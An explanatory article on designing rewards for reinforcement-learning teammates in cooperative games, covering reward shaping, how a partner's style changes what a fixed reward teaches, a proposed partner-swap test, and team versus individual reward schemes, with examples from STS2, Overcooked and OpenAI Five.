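# Designing rewards for cooperative game agents whose teammates vary

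## What a reward function does in a team game

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent receives a number after each action and gradually changes its behaviour to increase the total. The reward function is the rule that produces these numbers, and it is the designer's main way of specifying what the agent should do. Game studios and research groups use reinforcement learning to train computer-controlled players, including teammates for people. Teammates are harder to design than solo players because the behaviour that a reward function produces also depends on how everyone else in the game plays.

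### One player and a goal

In a simple example, a footballer is alone with the ball on a pitch with three zones: own half, midfield and goal. The state is everything that affects what can happen next, which here is the player's zone. The player has two actions, forward and back. Each move succeeds with probability 0.8; otherwise the player stays in place. Carrying the ball into the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the attack. Every other outcome gives 0. A policy is a rule for choosing actions based on what the agent observes, such as "always go forward".

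The agent learns to maximise its return, the sum of its rewards over time. Most versions shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ for each step of delay:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, a goal counts 1 on this step, 0.9 on the next and 0.81 on the one after that. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) works out the expected returns for a three-cell corridor, which the pitch copies. From midfield, the expected return V of going forward satisfies V = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.9 × V, which gives about 0.98. The same reasoning gives about 0.86 from the player's own half. Moving from there to midfield earns no reward but raises the expected return, so an agent that has estimated these values can tell a good move from a bad one long before any goal.

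A Markov decision process consists of states, actions, transition probabilities, rewards and a discount factor. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The agent usually starts without knowing the transition probabilities, so it has to use play to estimate what it needs. Work on game agents often uses two algorithms for this, DQN and PPO. DQN uses a neural network to estimate the return of each action and picks the action with the highest estimate. PPO adjusts the policy itself, making actions that turned out well more likely.

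### Sparse rewards and shaping

A reward for goals alone is sparse, meaning that the agent receives it only for the result that matters. An untrained agent acts more or less at random, and until it happens to score, the reward gives it no reason to prefer any action to another. If a goal takes five particular actions in a row, and the agent has six to choose from at each step, random play finds the sequence about once in 7,776 tries. Even when the agent scores, it receives only a single number at the end and still has to work out which of its actions led to the goal. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists both difficulties, exploration and the assignment of credit over time, among the reasons poor reward signals slow learning.

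Reward shaping is the usual remedy. The designer adds smaller rewards for intermediate events that tend to lead to the result:

reward at each step = sparse reward + Σ (shaping weight × number of events of that kind)

The sum includes each kind of event the designer has chosen to reward or penalise. Penalised events, such as losing the ball, have negative weights.

*Google Research Football* (Kurach, Raichuk and colleagues, 2019) simulates full eleven-a-side matches and comes with two reward functions, one sparse and one shaped. The sparse version gives +1 for a goal scored and −1 for a goal conceded. The shaped version divides the opponent's side of the pitch into ten regions by distance from the goal and adds 0.1 the first time the team has the ball in each region. These bonuses can add up to 1 over a match, as much as one goal. A player who scores from long range would otherwise miss the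 bonuses for the regions it skipped, so a goal also earns any bonuses not yet collected.

Against the hardest built-in opponent, agents needed the shaped reward and 500 million training steps to reach a positive average goal difference. Shaping sped up learning for the two methods that adjust a policy directly, including PPO, but a variant of DQN did about as well without it.

*Zero-Incentive Dynamics* (2025) notes that careless shaping bonuses can change which policy is optimal, so that the agent learns to collect bonuses instead of doing what the designer intended.

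### Teammates as part of the environment

With more than one player, the Markov decision process becomes a Markov game. Each player has its own actions and its own reward function. All players act at the same time, and the next state depends on all their actions. In a purely cooperative game, every player receives the same reward. In a match between two teams, players cooperate with their teammates and compete against the other team.

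Suppose a midfielder with the ball can pass or dribble, while a teammate either runs forward or stays back. The sparse reward is 1 for a goal, and the table gives made-up probabilities that the attack ends in a goal.

| | Teammate runs | Teammate stays back |
|---|---|---|
| Midfielder passes | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Midfielder dribbles | 0.4 | 0.6 |

If the midfielder is the learner and the teammate follows a fixed policy of running on 80% of attacks, passing scores with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74 and dribbling with probability 0.44. With a teammate who runs on only 20% of attacks, the probability drops to 0.26 for passing and rises to 0.56 for dribbling. The learner can find the better action in either case without representing the teammate at all, because a teammate with a fixed policy is part of the environment, like a slope in the pitch.

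Garrido-Merchán proves the general version. Write a for the learner's action, b for the combined actions of everyone else, and π(b | s) for the probability that their fixed policies produce b in state s. The learner then faces an ordinary Markov decision process with

- transition probabilities T′(s′ | s, a) = Σ π(b | s) × T(s′ | s, a, b), and
- expected rewards R′(s, a) = Σ π(b | s) × R(s, a, b),

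where both sums run over b, and R(s, a, b) is the learner's expected reward for that combination of actions. Opponents enter the averages in exactly the same way as partners. Any single-agent algorithm can work on the resulting problem. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, did this quite literally: they built a model of a human player into a cooking game, treated its choices as part of the game's dynamics, and trained an agent with PPO on what remained.

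The result requires the other players to react only to the current state. It still applies to a partner with a memory, such as one who stops running after two bad passes, if the state includes that memory. If the learner cannot see the memory, part of the state is hidden, and the learner has to infer it from play. A partner's style is also hidden state that the learner has to infer if it does not know the style in advance.

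The optimal policy for this averaged problem is the learner's best response to those particular partners and opponents. The best response is to pass when playing with the frequent runner and to dribble when playing with the other teammate, even though the reward function is the same in both cases.

### When the others learn too

A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one per player, in which each policy is a best response to the rest, so no player can gain by changing its own policy alone. The table contains two equilibria in which nobody randomises. If the midfielder passes and the teammate runs, the pair scores 90% of the time. If the midfielder dribbles and the teammate stays back, they score 60% of the time. In both cases, either player would do worse by switching alone. When all players share one reward, the best joint policy is always an equilibrium, but Garrido-Merchán shows that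 an equilibrium can be arbitrarily worse than the best joint policy. A designer who knows only that the agents reached an equilibrium therefore knows little about how well they play.

Which equilibrium a team reaches can depend on where it starts. Suppose the two players take turns learning, and the midfielder goes first. If the teammate initially runs 20% of the time, the midfielder learns to dribble. The teammate then learns that staying back is better beside a dribbler, and the pair settles at 60%. If the teammate initially runs 80% of the time, the same procedure ends at 90%.

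If both learn at the same time, the averages in the formulas above change while the learner is still estimating them. What it learned about passing last week describes how its teammate used to play. Garrido-Merchán points out that the convergence guarantee of Q-learning, the method underlying DQN, no longer holds here because it assumes an environment that does not change. In *On Multi-Agent Learning in Team Sports Games* (2019), Zhao, Borovikov and colleagues at the game company Electronic Arts said this changing environment was why agents that learn independently do badly in practice. As a first step, they trained the agents of a team one at a time.

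Self-play is the most common way to supply the other players. The learner plays with copies of itself, or with other agents that learn alongside it, so no one has to write scripts or collect human data. It has produced very strong players of competitive games such as Go and StarCraft. But *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports that in cooperative games, agents trained by self-play often fail to coordinate with partners they have not met, because they settle on habits that work only with themselves.

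Carroll and colleagues explain the difference between competitive and cooperative games with two small game trees. In the competitive one, the agent plans for the opponent's best reply and expects 3 points, but the opponent blunders and the agent gets 7. In the cooperative one, the agent counts on a perfect partner and heads for an outcome worth 8, but the partner blunders and both get 1, the worst result on the tree. An agent that expects perfect play benefits from an opponent's mistakes but is hurt by a partner's, and also by a partner's sensible choices that differ from its own habits. A high return in self-play therefore measures how well two policies work together, and it can be very weak evidence of how either would do with other partners.

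### Two test games

Much of the evidence on rewards and partners comes from two simulated games.

The first is STS2, short for simple team sports simulator, which the Electronic Arts researchers used to study strategy without the fine detail of a commercial sports game. Two teams of equal size compete for possession and try to put the ball past the other's goal line. Chance affects both possession and goals, which makes the simulator hard for learning agents, according to *Hierarchical Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Skill Discovery* (2019). The state consists of the players' positions and velocities and which player has the ball. Each player has six actions: left, right, forward, backward, pass and shoot. A person, a hand-written script or a trained policy can control any player. The most relevant version here is two against two, the smallest in which an agent has a teammate.

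The main shaped reward in STS2 gives an agent +1 for a goal and −1 for a goal conceded, plus 0.8 when it wins the ball and −0.8 when it loses it. An agent whose team wins 1–0, and who wins the ball three times and loses it twice, receives 1 + 0.8 × (3 − 2) = 1.8 before discounting. The possession terms made a large difference even without teammates. In one-against-one matches against a scripted opponent, Zhao and colleagues found that adding these terms raised a DQN agent's share of the goals from 22% to 80%.

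The second game is Overcooked, a simplified version of a commercial video game about running a kitchen, which Carroll and colleagues built to make coordination difficult. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and serve it. Both players get 20 points for each soup served. Each cook can move in four directions, stand still or "interact" with whatever it is facing, and the researchers scored agents on 400-step games.

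The original five kitchens pose different problems. Cramped Room is so tight that the cooks keep bumping into each other. In Coordination Ring, they have to agree on which direction to walk around the kitchen. Forced Coordination splits the kitchen so that neither cook can make and serve a soup alone. In Asymmetric Advantages, each cook is better placed for a different part of the job. In Counter Circuit, the efficient plan is to pass onions across a counter, but that plan is not obvious.

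Because making a soup takes a long chain of actions, Carroll and colleagues also shaped the reward. They rewarded the agents for putting an onion in a pot, picking up a dish while a soup was cooking, and taking the soup out with a dish, and they steadily reduced these extra rewards to zero during training. Overcooked has since become the standard test for cooperation with unfamiliar partners. Zhang and colleagues count more than 700 papers that use it this way.

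### The designer's problem

A designer controls the reward function, but an agent's behaviour is a best response, or an attempt at one, to both that function and a particular set of other players. The designer therefore can't predict what a shaping weight will do without knowing who else is playing. Suppose the designer wants the midfielder to pass more and adds a bonus of 0.4 for each pass. Beside the teammate who runs 80% of the time, the midfielder already passes, so the bonus doesn't change its behaviour. Beside the teammate who runs 20% of the time, the bonus raises the value of passing from 0.26 to 0.66, above the 0.56 for dribbling. The midfielder starts to pass, and the share of attacks on which the team scores falls from 56% to 26%. A bonus of 0.2 would not have changed the midfielder's behaviour beside either teammate.

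In *Winning Isn't Everything*, Zhao, Borovikov and colleagues (2019) describe meeting this problem at Electronic Arts. They wanted a computer-controlled teammate that would complement a human player's style, defending beside an attacker and attacking beside a defender. In two-against-two STS2 matches, the same reward function produced an attacking agent beside one partner and a defensive agent beside another. They concluded that the teammate's style, as well as the reward function, had shaped the agent's behaviour, and that this made reward shaping "extremely challenging". Retuning the reward weights for every possible partner is impractical when the partners are human players. The researchers were instead looking into meta-policies, which are single policies that adapt to a variety of teammates and opponents without much tuning.

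## Measuring how a partner changes what the reward teaches

### The Electronic Arts experiments

In 2019, Zhao and colleagues at Electronic Arts put one learning agent into two-against-two STS2 matches and had a hand-written script play the other three positions. The agent learned with DQN and received ±1 for goals and ±0.8 only when it won or lost the ball itself. The researchers had first applied the possession reward whenever anyone on the agent's team won or lost the ball, but the agent learned no useful attack or defence and its team lost overall.

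The agent became an attacker when it was rewarded for its own possession of the ball. It chased opponents down, took the ball and tried to shoot. It scored 54% of all the goals in its matches, while its partner scored 20% and each opponent scored 13%.

The team was winning, but the partner had the ball only 18% of the time, less than either opponent. To make the agent help its partner score, the researchers added a penalty of 0.8 whenever the partner lost the ball to the other team. They trained the agent with this penalty and the same scripted partner. The agent then spent more time defending its own goal, and it passed to its partner when it won the ball. The partner scored 46% of the goals and the agent 20%.

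In the next experiment, the researchers dropped the penalty and replaced the scripted partner with the trained attacker, which they later named DQN-1. They then trained a new agent, DQN-2, beside it with the same reward function that had produced DQN-1. DQN-2 became a defender. By the researchers' account, it protected the goal, recovered the ball and passed it to DQN-1, which scored 50% of the goals to DQN-2's 26%.

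| Learner | Partner | Goals: learner | Goals: partner | Goals: both opponents | Possession: learner | Possession: partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN-1 | Script | 54% | 20% | 26% | 30% | 18% |
| Agent with partner-loss penalty | Script | 20% | 46% | 34% | 36% | 22% |
| DQN-2, same reward as DQN-1 | DQN-1 | 26% | 50% | 24% | 22% | 28% |

An agent can therefore learn to defend because of its reward function or its partner, and someone who sees only the finished agent can't tell which. But the team's share of the goals fell from 74% with DQN-1 and the script to 66% when the penalty made the learner defend, while it was 76% when DQN-1 and DQN-2 played together.

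The researchers repeated the sequential training with PPO, and the agents again split into an attacker and a defender. The PPO pair beat the DQN pair 55:45, although both pairs had trained only against scripted opponents. PPO needed experience equal to about six months of human play, while DQN needed about five years. Rainbow, an extended version of DQN, failed in every experiment. Training a single policy to control both players at once also failed with every reward function the researchers tried.

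Changing the opponent also changed what the agent learned. In one-against-one matches with the same goal and possession rewards, a PPO agent trained against the script learned to stall by wandering around its own half with the ball until time ran out. The script never chased an opponent who had the ball there, so neither side scored.

Stalling makes some sense under this reward function. An agent that keeps the ball gains no further reward but loses none. An agent that heads for goal gains 1 if it scores and loses 0.8 if it gives the ball away. Ignoring what happens afterwards, the attempt has a positive expected reward only if it succeeds more than 0.8/1.8, or 44%, of the time, which is hard for an agent early in training. Stalling still wasn't the best response, since a DQN agent with the same reward easily outscored the same script. PPO had settled on a policy that small changes did not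 improve.

The researchers then trained a PPO agent against that DQN agent with the same reward function. This time the PPO agent attacked, and it scored 86% of the goals. The DQN agent had learned to chase whoever had the ball, so keeping the ball in one's own half was presumably no longer safe. The score doesn't prove that PPO is the better algorithm, because the DQN agent was no longer learning, played deterministically, and had never faced the PPO agent, which had trained specifically to beat it.

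### Weaknesses in the evidence

Zhao and colleagues give one set of percentages for each pairing, without error bars. They don't report how many matches the percentages come from or how many times they repeated the training.

The missing number of matches matters less for the main contrast, between DQN-1's 54% and DQN-2's 26%. If each pairing had produced only 100 goals, and the goals were independent, that gap would still be about four standard errors, so chance in the matches alone would be a poor explanation. The gap between DQN-2's 26% and the 20% that the script scored beside DQN-1 would be only about one standard error.

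The missing repeats are more serious, because two training runs with the same reward function and partner can end in different policies. Each run starts from different random network weights and encounters different situations. With one reported result per pairing, it is unclear how much of the change from attacker to defender came from the new partner and how much might have appeared in a rerun with the old one. The PPO pair helps somewhat, because the roles came out the same way with a different algorithm, but the researchers describe those roles without giving any numbers.

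The word "defensive" also rests mostly on watching the agents play. The published statistics cover goals and possession but not steals, blocked shots, passes or positions. A low share of the goals can mean that a player defends or that its partner gets to the ball first. The script, playing beside DQN-1, scored 20% of the goals with 18% of the possession, and the researchers described it as not taking much part. DQN-2, also playing beside DQN-1, scored 26% with 22%, and they described it as a defender. These figures aren't enough to distinguish a defender from a player that takes little part, though the researchers watched the matches and may well have been right.

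Some comparisons are slightly more informative. Two copies of DQN-1 should split their team's goals about evenly if the game treats both positions alike. DQN-2 scored only about a third of its team's goals, so it played either differently from DQN-1 or less well. The two "defenders" also differed in how much they had the ball. The agent trained with the partner-loss penalty had it the most of any player, and DQN-2 had it the least.

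The researchers republished the DQN-1 and DQN-2 results in a journal article, *Winning Is Not Everything* (Zhao, Borovikov and colleagues, 2020), with identical figures but different descriptions of the agents. In the 2019 workshop paper, the partner was "traditional game AI", the same kind of script that controlled the opponents. In the article, Zhao and colleagues call it a "low-skill" agent, standing in for a novice human player, and present DQN-1 as a high-skill attacker. If that is accurate, replacing the script with DQN-1 changed the partner's skill as well as its style, and DQN-2 might have left the scoring to DQN-1 simply because DQN-1 was better at it.

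The two versions also differ on PPO. The workshop paper reports the stalling agent in one-against-one matches and says that PPO pairs formed normal attacking and defending roles in two-against-two. The journal article describes the stalling in almost the same words but attributes it to the two-against-two experiments. It also says that PPO's final policy beside the low-skill partner was similar to DQN's. The workshop account is easier to follow because it gives a separate result for each setting, and the journal passage may be a mistake made in condensing it.

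These experiments make the partner effect plausible but don't show how large or reliable it is. The way rewards add up is a stronger reason to expect the effect.

### Returns as event counts

Write wₖ for the points that the reward function gives for each event of kind k, such as a goal or a ball won. Because the return is a sum, its expected value can be rearranged by kind of event:

expected return = Σ wₖ × Nₖ

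Nₖ is the expected number of events of kind k, with later events discounted:

Nₖ = E[events of kind k now + γ × events at the next step + γ² × events at the step after + …]

Researchers call these expected counts a policy's successor features. *Successor Features for Transfer in Alternating Markov Games* (2025) gives the same formula in vector form and uses it to calculate how well a policy would do on a new task. A designer who has the counts can change the weights and recalculate the policy's return without playing another match.

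That shortcut works only while the other players stay the same. *Is Per-Agent Policy Composition Safe?* (2026) points out that changing teammates in a cooperative team changes the process the counts were based on, so the old counts may no longer apply. The designer chooses the weights, but the counts depend on the learner, its partner and the opponents together.

A learner with two possible policies, A and B, does better with A when

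Σ wₖ × (Nₖ for A − Nₖ for B) > 0.

A partner can therefore change the learner's choice only by changing the differences between the counts. If a partner scores an extra goal per match whatever the learner does, the return of both policies rises equally and the learner has no reason to change. Covering becomes more attractive if the partner scores more only when someone covers behind it.

In this invented example, the learner can either attack or cover. The table gives the expected events in a short spell of play, without discounting. It counts goals for the whole team, but balls won and lost only for the learner. The weights are again ±1 for goals and ±0.8 for possession.

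| Partner | Learner | Goals for | Goals against | Balls won | Balls lost | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive | Attacks | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.36 |
| Passive | Covers | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.14 |
| Attacking | Attacks | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Attacking | Covers | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.54 |

The return in the top row, for example, is 0.5 − 0.3 + 0.8 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.36. The reward function is the same with both partners, but the learner's best response differs. With the passive partner, the team hardly scores unless the learner attacks, so attacking is best. Covering is best with the attacking partner, because a second attacker adds no goals and leaves the team's own goal exposed.

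The reversal here occurs even when only goals are counted. Attacking is then better by 0.3 with the passive partner, and covering is better by 0.3 with the attacking partner. The possession rewards favour covering with both partners, because the covering learner loses the ball less often.

The example also shows how a designer could train a defender by changing the reward function. If the possession weight is w instead of 0.8, attacking beside the passive partner earns 0.2 + 0.2w and covering earns −0.1 + 0.3w, so covering becomes the better policy once w exceeds 3. Beside the attacking partner, attacking earns 0 for any w and covering earns 0.3 + 0.3w, so no positive w will produce a second attacker.

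The effect of the partner-loss penalty in the Electronic Arts experiments also depends on the partner. The penalty is proportional to the number of times the partner loses the ball, so its effect depends on how far the learner can reduce that number. With a partner who seldom loses the ball, the same penalty would have little effect.

Suppose the designer wants the learner to shoot more and adds a bonus of b for each shot. Suppose also that, with either partner, the learner takes 0.6 shots per spell when attacking and 0.1 when covering. With the attacking partner, the returns become 0.6b for attacking and 0.54 + 0.1b for covering, so attacking is the better policy when b is above 1.08.

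With a bonus of 1.1, attacking earns 0.66 and covering 0.65, so the learner goes back to attacking. The team's goal difference drops from +0.3 to 0 per spell, but the learner's return rises from 0.54 to 0.66, so a designer who watched only the return would think the change had worked. With the passive partner, the same bonus raises the learner's return but doesn't change its behaviour, because it was already attacking.

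A small change in the partner can also change the learner's behaviour abruptly. Suppose the partner attacks in a fraction p of the spells and is passive in the rest, and the learner has to choose one policy for all of them. Attacking earns 0.36 × (1 − p), and covering earns 0.14 × (1 − p) + 0.54p. The two are equal when p is about 0.29, so attacking earns more with a partner who attacks in 25% of the spells, and covering earns more with one who attacks in 35%. Covering is also the better policy with partners who attack in 40% and in 100% of the spells, even though those two partners would look very different to an observer.

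In the attack-or-cover example, the learner does better by doing what the partner leaves undone. Other games reward doing the same as the partner, as when two Overcooked cooks choose a direction around Coordination Ring. *When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?* (2025) gives a mathematical condition for when a team gains from its agents behaving differently from one another, in games where agents divide their effort among tasks. The condition depends on how the reward combines the agents' efforts within each task and then combines the results across tasks.

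Suppose two players each divide one unit of effort between attacking and covering. Only the larger effort on each task counts, and the team's reward is the lower of the two task scores. If one player attacks and the other covers, both tasks score 1, so the team scores 1. If both players divide their effort in the same way, the team scores at most 0.5. If the rules are reversed, so that the smaller effort on each task counts and the team receives the higher task score, the team scores 1 when both players attack and 0 when one attacks and the other covers. How the rules of movement and play interact with such a reward is still an open question, according to the same work, so the designer of agents for a game like STS2 has to find out by experiment.

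### The partner-swap test

The experiment holds the reward function fixed, changes the partner, and trains the learner again:

1. Fix the reward function, the learning algorithm, the opponents and the amount of training.
2. Choose two or more partners and stop them from learning.
3. Train a new learner from scratch beside each partner, and repeat this with several random seeds. A seed is the number that determines a run's random choices, including the starting weights of the network.
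4. Switch learning off, play the same number of matches with each pair, and count the events for every player.
5. Play each trained learner beside the partners it did not train with, and count the same events.
6. Compare the counts across partners, and compare those differences with the variation between seeds.

The opponents need to stay fixed because they also affect the counts. The learning algorithm affects them too, since it can fail to find the best response. In the one-against-one matches, DQN and PPO had the same reward function and the same scripted opponent, but one learned to attack and the other to stall. The test therefore measures the policy that a particular algorithm learns when paired with each partner.

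The fifth step separates two easily confused effects of a new partner. The partner changes what happens in a match even if the learner keeps the same policy. It may also lead the learner to a different policy, but only if the learner trains with that partner.

In the invented example, a learner trained beside the passive partner attacks, and its team concedes 0.3 goals per spell. If that learner is moved beside the attacking partner without further training, the team concedes 0.5. A new learner trained beside the attacking partner learns to cover, and the team concedes 0.2. Comparing 0.3 with 0.5 suggests that an attacking partner makes the team concede more, and comparing 0.3 with 0.2 suggests the opposite. The first comparison measures only the effect of changing the partner, which adds 0.2 goals conceded, while the second also includes the effect of learning to play with that partner,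 which removes 0.3.

*Hierarchical Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Skill Discovery* measured only the meeting effect. Its researchers trained whole teams in three-against-three STS2 matches, then replaced one or two players with scripts, with no further learning. Teams trained with QMIX, a method that trains agents together on a shared reward, won 55% of their matches with their original members, 48% with one scripted teammate and 45% with two. Their losses rose from 23% to 44% and then 51%, and the remaining matches were draws. The hierarchical method, in which agents choose among learned skills, coped better with the scripts, winning 46%, 49% and 52% in the same three conditions. These results show how well finished policies cope with unfamiliar teammates, but not what the QMIX agents would have learned if the scripts had been on the team from the start.

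*Learning to Cooperate with Completely Unknown Teammates* (2022) describes training a separate DQN agent from scratch with each of five types of teammate in Half Field Offense, a simulated football task, using the same reward function throughout. The researchers wanted a library with one suitable policy for each type, but the same procedure would produce the learners for a partner-swap test.

*Towards Open Ad Hoc Teamwork Using Graph-based Policy Learning* (2020) trained agents with one type of teammate at a time in two small games, Wolfpack and level-based foraging, and tested them with the other types. No policy reached the best performance with every type, even when it had trained with all of them. Either the teammates required different behaviour, or training failed to find the best policy that one agent could have learned. Event counts would help to distinguish these explanations by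 showing what the agents did differently.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) ran the closest modern equivalent of the full test in *ZSC-Eval*, a toolkit for testing how well agents cooperate with new partners. In Overcooked and Google Research Football, they created partners with different habits by adding bonuses and penalties for particular events to each partner's reward. The learner beside each partner received only the original game reward. They then recorded how often the learner caused each kind of event per episode, on average. Differences between these counts show how the learned behaviour varied with the partner while the learner's reward stayed the same.

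Wang and colleagues trained each learner and its partner at the same time, so the learner is only an approximate best response to the partner's final policy. They also counted each learner's events while it played with its own partner, so the differences include both the partner's direct effect and the effect of learning. Pairing the learners with each other's partners, as in the fifth step, would separate these effects.

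### Choosing partners and events

Partners for the test should differ in ways that could matter to the learner. *Generating Teammates for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents via Best-Response Diversity* (2022) points out that teammates can differ greatly on the surface and still have the same best response. Wang and colleagues found that selecting partners for the variety of their own behaviour gave less varied best responses than selecting directly for the variety of the best responses. If the learner behaves the same beside two partners, they may be too similar in the respects that matter, so the result doesn't show that the reward function will produce the same behaviour beside every partner.

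It also helps to change one thing at a time. If the journal description is right, the Electronic Arts researchers replaced a weak script with a strong attacker, which changed skill and style together. *Compete and Compose* (2024) describes a more controlled pair of partners for a modified version of STS2. The "simple" player runs towards the opponents' goal with the ball, passes to teammates who are closer, and shoots when near. It also runs forward when a teammate has the ball, and moves between the ball carrier and its own goal when the opponents have it. The "defensive" player behaves the same way with the ball but drops back towards its own goal whenever it loses or lacks possession. Swapping the two changes the partner's positioning but not its shooting and passing rules. The partners could still differ in how much they help a team win, so a designer should compare their results with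 the same teammate before attributing a difference to style.

The events a test counts determine what it can detect. The Electronic Arts experiments measured goals and possession, which left the meaning of "defensive" unclear. *Hierarchical Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Skill Discovery* offers a better example in the same simulator. The researchers counted goals, shots, steals, successful passes made and received, and rebounds (balls recovered after the team's own missed shots), and reported averages and standard errors over 100 test matches. They also mapped where on the pitch the agents used each skill. One skill produced the most shots and another the most goals, a difference that a single measure of "attacking" would have hidden. A third skill produced steals, and the agents used it mainly when the other team had the ball. Steals therefore need to be compared with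 the time a team spends without the ball, since a strong attacking partner can reduce the number of chances to make one.

The counts should include the partner's events, because a team can earn a high reward even when one partner does little. Mao and Perrault (2026), in *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies*, trained pairs of small language models to play Overcooked by choosing from menus of actions such as picking up an onion. In Asymmetric Advantages, where each cook can reach everything needed for a soup, the pair earned a high reward, but one agent did nearly all the work. It covered every stage of making a soup while its partner chose to wait 72% of the time, and they never handed each other anything.

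Mao and Perrault also ran each agent without a partner. In Asymmetric Advantages, one agent delivered four soups alone and the other delivered two. In Forced Coordination, where the cooks depend on each other, trained pairs delivered 7.57 soups on average, but each agent alone delivered none. The same training method produced cooperation in Forced Coordination and an idle partner in Asymmetric Advantages. The researchers checked the division of work in detail on only one seed, so it may differ in other runs.

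*Who is Helping Whom?* (2025) paired leading Overcooked agents with people and with learned models of people, and measured how much teammates relied on each other's actions. The agents had earned high rewards in earlier work, but their teams consistently showed little of this reliance. A partner-swap test would therefore benefit from counting events that need both players, such as one cook putting an onion on a counter and the other putting it in a pot.

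The number of training runs limits how confident a designer can be in any difference between partners. In one of Mao and Perrault's other games, a model collected about 106 apples on average over five seeds, with a standard deviation of 51. Part of that variation came from giving each run a different menu of actions, but relying on a single run is still risky. If the partner made no difference and there were two runs with each of two partners, both runs with one of the partners would still produce more steals than both runs with the other a third of the time. With three runs per partner, complete separation like this would happen 10% of the time, and with five runs 0.8%. Playing more matches with the same trained agents makes each agent's counts more precise, but it can't replace extra training runs.

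## Deciding who is paid for what

Besides setting the shaping weights, the designer has to decide which agents receive the points. Zhao and colleagues found in STS2 that this choice can determine whether an agent learns anything useful. The main options are:

| Scheme | What the agent receives |
|---|---|
| Team reward | The team's total or average points |
| Individual reward | Points only for events it causes itself |
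| Blend | (1 − τ) × own points + τ × team average |
| Difference reward | The team's result, minus the result without the agent's action |
| Human gain | What a human teammate achieves, minus what that person would have achieved anyway |

### Shooting or passing

Suppose the learner has the ball near the goal. It can shoot, which scores 20% of the time, or pass to its one partner. Each goal gives its scorer 1 point. The learner's best response depends on the scheme and on how likely the partner is to score from a pass:

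| Chance that a pass leads to a goal | Individual reward | Blend with τ = 0.6 | Team reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Shoot | Pass | Pass |
| 0.3 | Shoot | Shoot | Pass |
| 0.1 | Shoot | Shoot | Shoot |

Under individual reward, the learner gets nothing for passing, so it shoots no matter how good its partner is. This ball-hogging hurts the team most when the partner is strong. A learner given team reward passes whenever its partner is more likely to score.

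The blend lies between the two. With τ = 0.6, a shot is worth 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.14 to the learner and a pass to the strongest partner is worth 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15, so the learner passes. With the middling partner, a pass is worth only 0.09, so the learner shoots and the team scores 20% of the time instead of 30%. In general, the learner passes only if the partner's chance of scoring is more than (2 − τ)/τ times its own. That factor is 1 under full sharing and 3 when τ is 0.5.

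### Noise and idleness

The team reward leads to the best choice with all three partners, but it is harder to learn from because the learner also receives points for events it didn't cause. Suppose five players earn points independently and with equal variance. The team's total then has five times the variance of one player's points, so the learner needs about five times as much experience to measure the effect of an action that changes only its own points. Averaging the players' points doesn't help, because dividing by five shrinks the effect along with the noise. An erratic partner adds more noise than a steady one, and a partner who rarely earns points adds almost none.

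Team reward can also produce idle agents. *Potential-based Credit Assignment for Cooperative RL-based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) explains that this "laziness" arises because an agent that behaves badly still collects rewards when the others behave well. The survey *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives the example of a football team rewarded only for goals, where the weaker player learns to avoid shooting.

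That player may be doing the right thing. In the passing example, a learner beside the strongest partner should never shoot. But if the same learner joins the weakest partner without further training and still passes every time, the team scores 10% of the time instead of 20%.

In other cases, the idle agent has failed to learn. *Learning Independently from Causality in Multi-Agent Environments* (2023) describes a simulated warehouse in which agents trained separately on a team reward left much of the work to one another. In the episode it shows, one agent carried almost no boxes. The paper notes that such an agent would be no use in a new team. A strong partner makes this failure more likely, since the reward stays high whatever the learner does.

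Team size also matters. *Towards a Better Understanding of Learning with Multiagent Teams* (2023) describes agents that share rewards for collecting food and water. In a team of two, one agent fetched food and the other water, and a team of four split into two pairs. Agents in teams of five and nine still took on complementary roles, but they got in each other's way even though the map had plenty of room. In the team of nine, two agents returned late in the episode to an area where they earned nothing for the team.

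Team reward often works well despite these problems. *Avalon-M1* (2026) cites earlier research in which PPO, trained on the team reward alone, matched more elaborate credit-assignment methods on StarCraft tasks, and hide-and-seek agents learned to divide labour under a team reward. In both cases the agents shared one set of network weights, which may discourage idleness because a habit of waiting for others would tend to spread to the whole team. A single agent learning alongside a scripted or human teammate does not have this protection.

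### Team spirit in Dota 2

OpenAI used a blended reward to train OpenAI Five, a team of five agents that beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in April 2019. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) calls the blending parameter τ "team spirit". If ρᵢ is the raw reward of player i, and ρ̄ is the average over the five players, then player i receives

rᵢ = (1 − τ)ρᵢ + τρ̄.

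Each player learns only from its own rewards at τ = 0, while all five receive the same amount at τ = 1. OpenAI ultimately wanted the agents to act for the whole team, but found that a lower τ gave a less noisy signal early in training, when the agents were still learning to fight and gather resources.

The raw rewards already mixed individual and team events. Winning the game gave every player 5 points, and destroying enemy buildings also rewarded the whole team. Gold, experience and deaths counted only for the player concerned. *Diversity is Strength* (2023) describes a similar division in simulated football, where some rewards go to every player and others only to the one who completes the task. The individual rewards differ between training agents and include a tiny bonus for holding the ball, to encourage a more cautious style.

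Changing τ also changes the relative weight of these events. In Dota 2, a player's own death carries a raw penalty of 1, which blending reduces to 1 − 0.8τ for that player, or 0.76 at τ = 0.3 and 0.2 at τ = 1. A win gives every player 5 at any τ. Before the game's other reward adjustments, a win therefore offsets five of a player's own deaths at τ = 0 and 25 at τ = 1. Raising τ without adjusting the weights gives each agent a stronger incentive to accept its own death for a win.

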